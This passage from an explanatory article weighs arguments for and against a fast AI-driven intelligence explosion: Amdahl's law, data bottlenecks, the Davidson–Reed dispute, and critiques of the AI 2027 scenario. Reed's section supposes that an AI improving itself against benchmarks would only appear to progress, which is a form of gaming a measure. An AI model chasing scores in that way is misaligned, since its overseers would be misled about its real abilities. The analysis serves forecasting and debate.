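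The acceleration in AI research might not last either, because Amdahl's law applies to training runs as well as to researchers' time. If AI agents can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing, they can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect agents to help more with easily checked tasks, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new architectures. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, because they have so far mostly taken the low-hanging fruit.

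Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) describes the same difficulty from the viewpoint of someone who trains models. An agent can lower a model's test loss (its error in predicting text), but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. Lambert thinks that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. The best researchers make many ideas work together, while existing benchmarks mostly reward an agent for improving a single number.

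Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He argues that an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would only seem to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over to the world outside the laboratory.

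In this case, the outcome depends on how far the skills transfer. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way they could transfer to fields that have no automatic verifier. An AI optimizing for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns new tasks from very few examples, and a model with that algorithm could learn those fields. If that happened, the remaining limits would be much the same as if there had never been a ceiling.

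### If there is no ceiling

If reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond its base model wherever it gets feedback, the main limits on an intelligence explosion are computing power, experiments and sample efficiency (how much a system learns from each example).

The computing power that trains a leading model can also run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach millions. But the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people, and the loop of AI improving AI would start slowly.

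Even a huge workforce of AI researchers has to wait for experiments. With a fixed number of chips, they could run more experiments only by making each one smaller or more efficient. Small experiments may still be informative, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. It is much less clear whether they can also identify a new architecture that works only at large scale, and r depends heavily on the answer.

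Computing power need not stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production, so an explosion might still follow even if the software loop were too weak to cause one alone. These loops take longer, since they involve factories. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips and data. People can also interrupt such loops. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

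Progress without a ceiling could be fast and broad, but only if systems learned unfamiliar work from little data. Davidson and Reed disagree mainly about how much human data these systems would need.

### The dispute over data

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson says he thinks AI companies will automate their own research first, because code is easy to check and they already employ the experts. The automated researchers would then look for a more sample-efficient way to learn. Davidson is confident that one exists because people already learn that way. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more.

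Davidson also expects the resulting skill at learning to transfer. A system that could quickly teach itself law, Pokémon and drug discovery in digital environments would probably have found a general method. It might then need only a small sample of human-made tasks to confirm that the method works elsewhere. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson told Transformer that he expects the market to supply whatever is missing.

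Reed doubts that the automated researchers would get that far so quickly, because AI research depends on scarce data. Researchers have to develop taste, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge this requires has never been written down, and some of it would have to come from studies nobody has run.

Reed gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, he suspects it would take months to collect enough recordings to start. The first attempt at training on them would fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add several years to the process. He also thinks inventing a new paradigm, such as human-like learning, is the kind of work automated researchers would be worst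 at.

Peter McIntyre's experience supports Reed's view of the present situation. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for several leading AI developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Designing good tasks requires expert attackers, and few people have that expertise. McIntyre says the methods could eventually scale faster, but "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

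Davidson's driving example is weaker than it looks, since the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. But it also supports his case by showing how much earlier learning can reduce the need for practice. A language model also starts with an enormous amount of earlier learning, yet it still needs far more examples than a person does.

His answer to Reed is also incomplete. Better sample efficiency reduces the number of examples a system needs, but somebody still has to produce them. Deployment could produce some quickly, since a thousand copies of a model working in a thousand offices would gather about four years of working experience in a day. But running more copies would not show any sooner whether a ten-year business strategy had succeeded. So the need for data seems likely to slow progress most in work where results take years to appear, and much less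 in office work with quick feedback, if employers allow the systems to do that work.

### The fast scenario and its critics

The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Transformer's description of this kind of scenario, AI first automates coding and AI research. Within months it produces synthetic data and training environments for its successors and finds a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. It then needs only a little human data or real-world use, and can transform the world within a year of automating its own improvement. The scenario therefore assumes that Davidson is right about sample efficiency and transfer, and that no step takes much longer than expected.

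Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple sum, that means a g of 0.1 to 0.2, so an improvement would eventually grow by only 11 to 25%. The gap is much wider than the one between 9% and 15% that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the difference would disappear if the productivity gains in the METR survey were closer to the truth than those reported by Anthropic's staff, so the result depends heavily on productivity gains that nobody has measured well.

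Naam also compares *AI 2027* with OpenAI's records. The scenario implied that by July 2026, leading models would succeed at 80% of coding tasks that take a person about 11 hours. On research tasks inside OpenAI, the models reached 80% success without human help only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which is 44 times shorter. Naam accepts that these are different kinds of task. A person may also step in to redirect an agent that would have finished by itself, so the records probably understate what the agents can do.

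This comparison counts against the assumption that AI can soon do research without people. It is weaker evidence about how strong the loop is today, because agents that need frequent help can still make researchers much more productive.

Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up its own development but expects friction to build up. He says runaway improvement assumes that the loop is closed, that each model produces bigger gains than the last, and that no efficiency is lost along the way. He expects all three assumptions to fail, partly because adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition. He predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential, which corresponds to a g of about 1. That would still be a lot of progress, and he expects socially destabilising changes within a few years.

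### Which arguments depend on the elicitation ceiling

| Argument | Does it need an elicitation ceiling? | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has to wait for new pretraining runs | Yes | Reinforcement learning that keeps solving problems the base model never solves |
| Missing data will slow progress (Reed) | No | Systems that learn new work from a few examples |
| Experts limit the supply of training environments (McIntyre) | No | Agents that build good environments without experts |
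| Friction will make improvement "lossy" (Lambert) | No | Agents that improve many qualities of a model at once |
| The loop is too weak (Naam; Cunningham and colleagues for the present) | No | Measurements showing larger research gains from each better model |

Most of the case for slow progress would therefore hold even if reinforcement learning had no ceiling. A ceiling could still make these obstacles worse. For example, it would reduce what agents contribute between pretraining runs, and so lower the extra research effort in Cunningham and colleagues' formula.

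The case for fast progress depends more on whether reinforcement learning can take models past the limits of their pretraining. In Davidson's account, AI systems learn mostly in digital environments, many of which other AI systems would build. If such practice only made existing abilities more reliable, it could not give a model abilities in law or drug discovery that its base model lacked. The automated researchers would first have to discover the efficient learning algorithm using abilities within their base model's reach, and then pretrain new models or replace pretraining.
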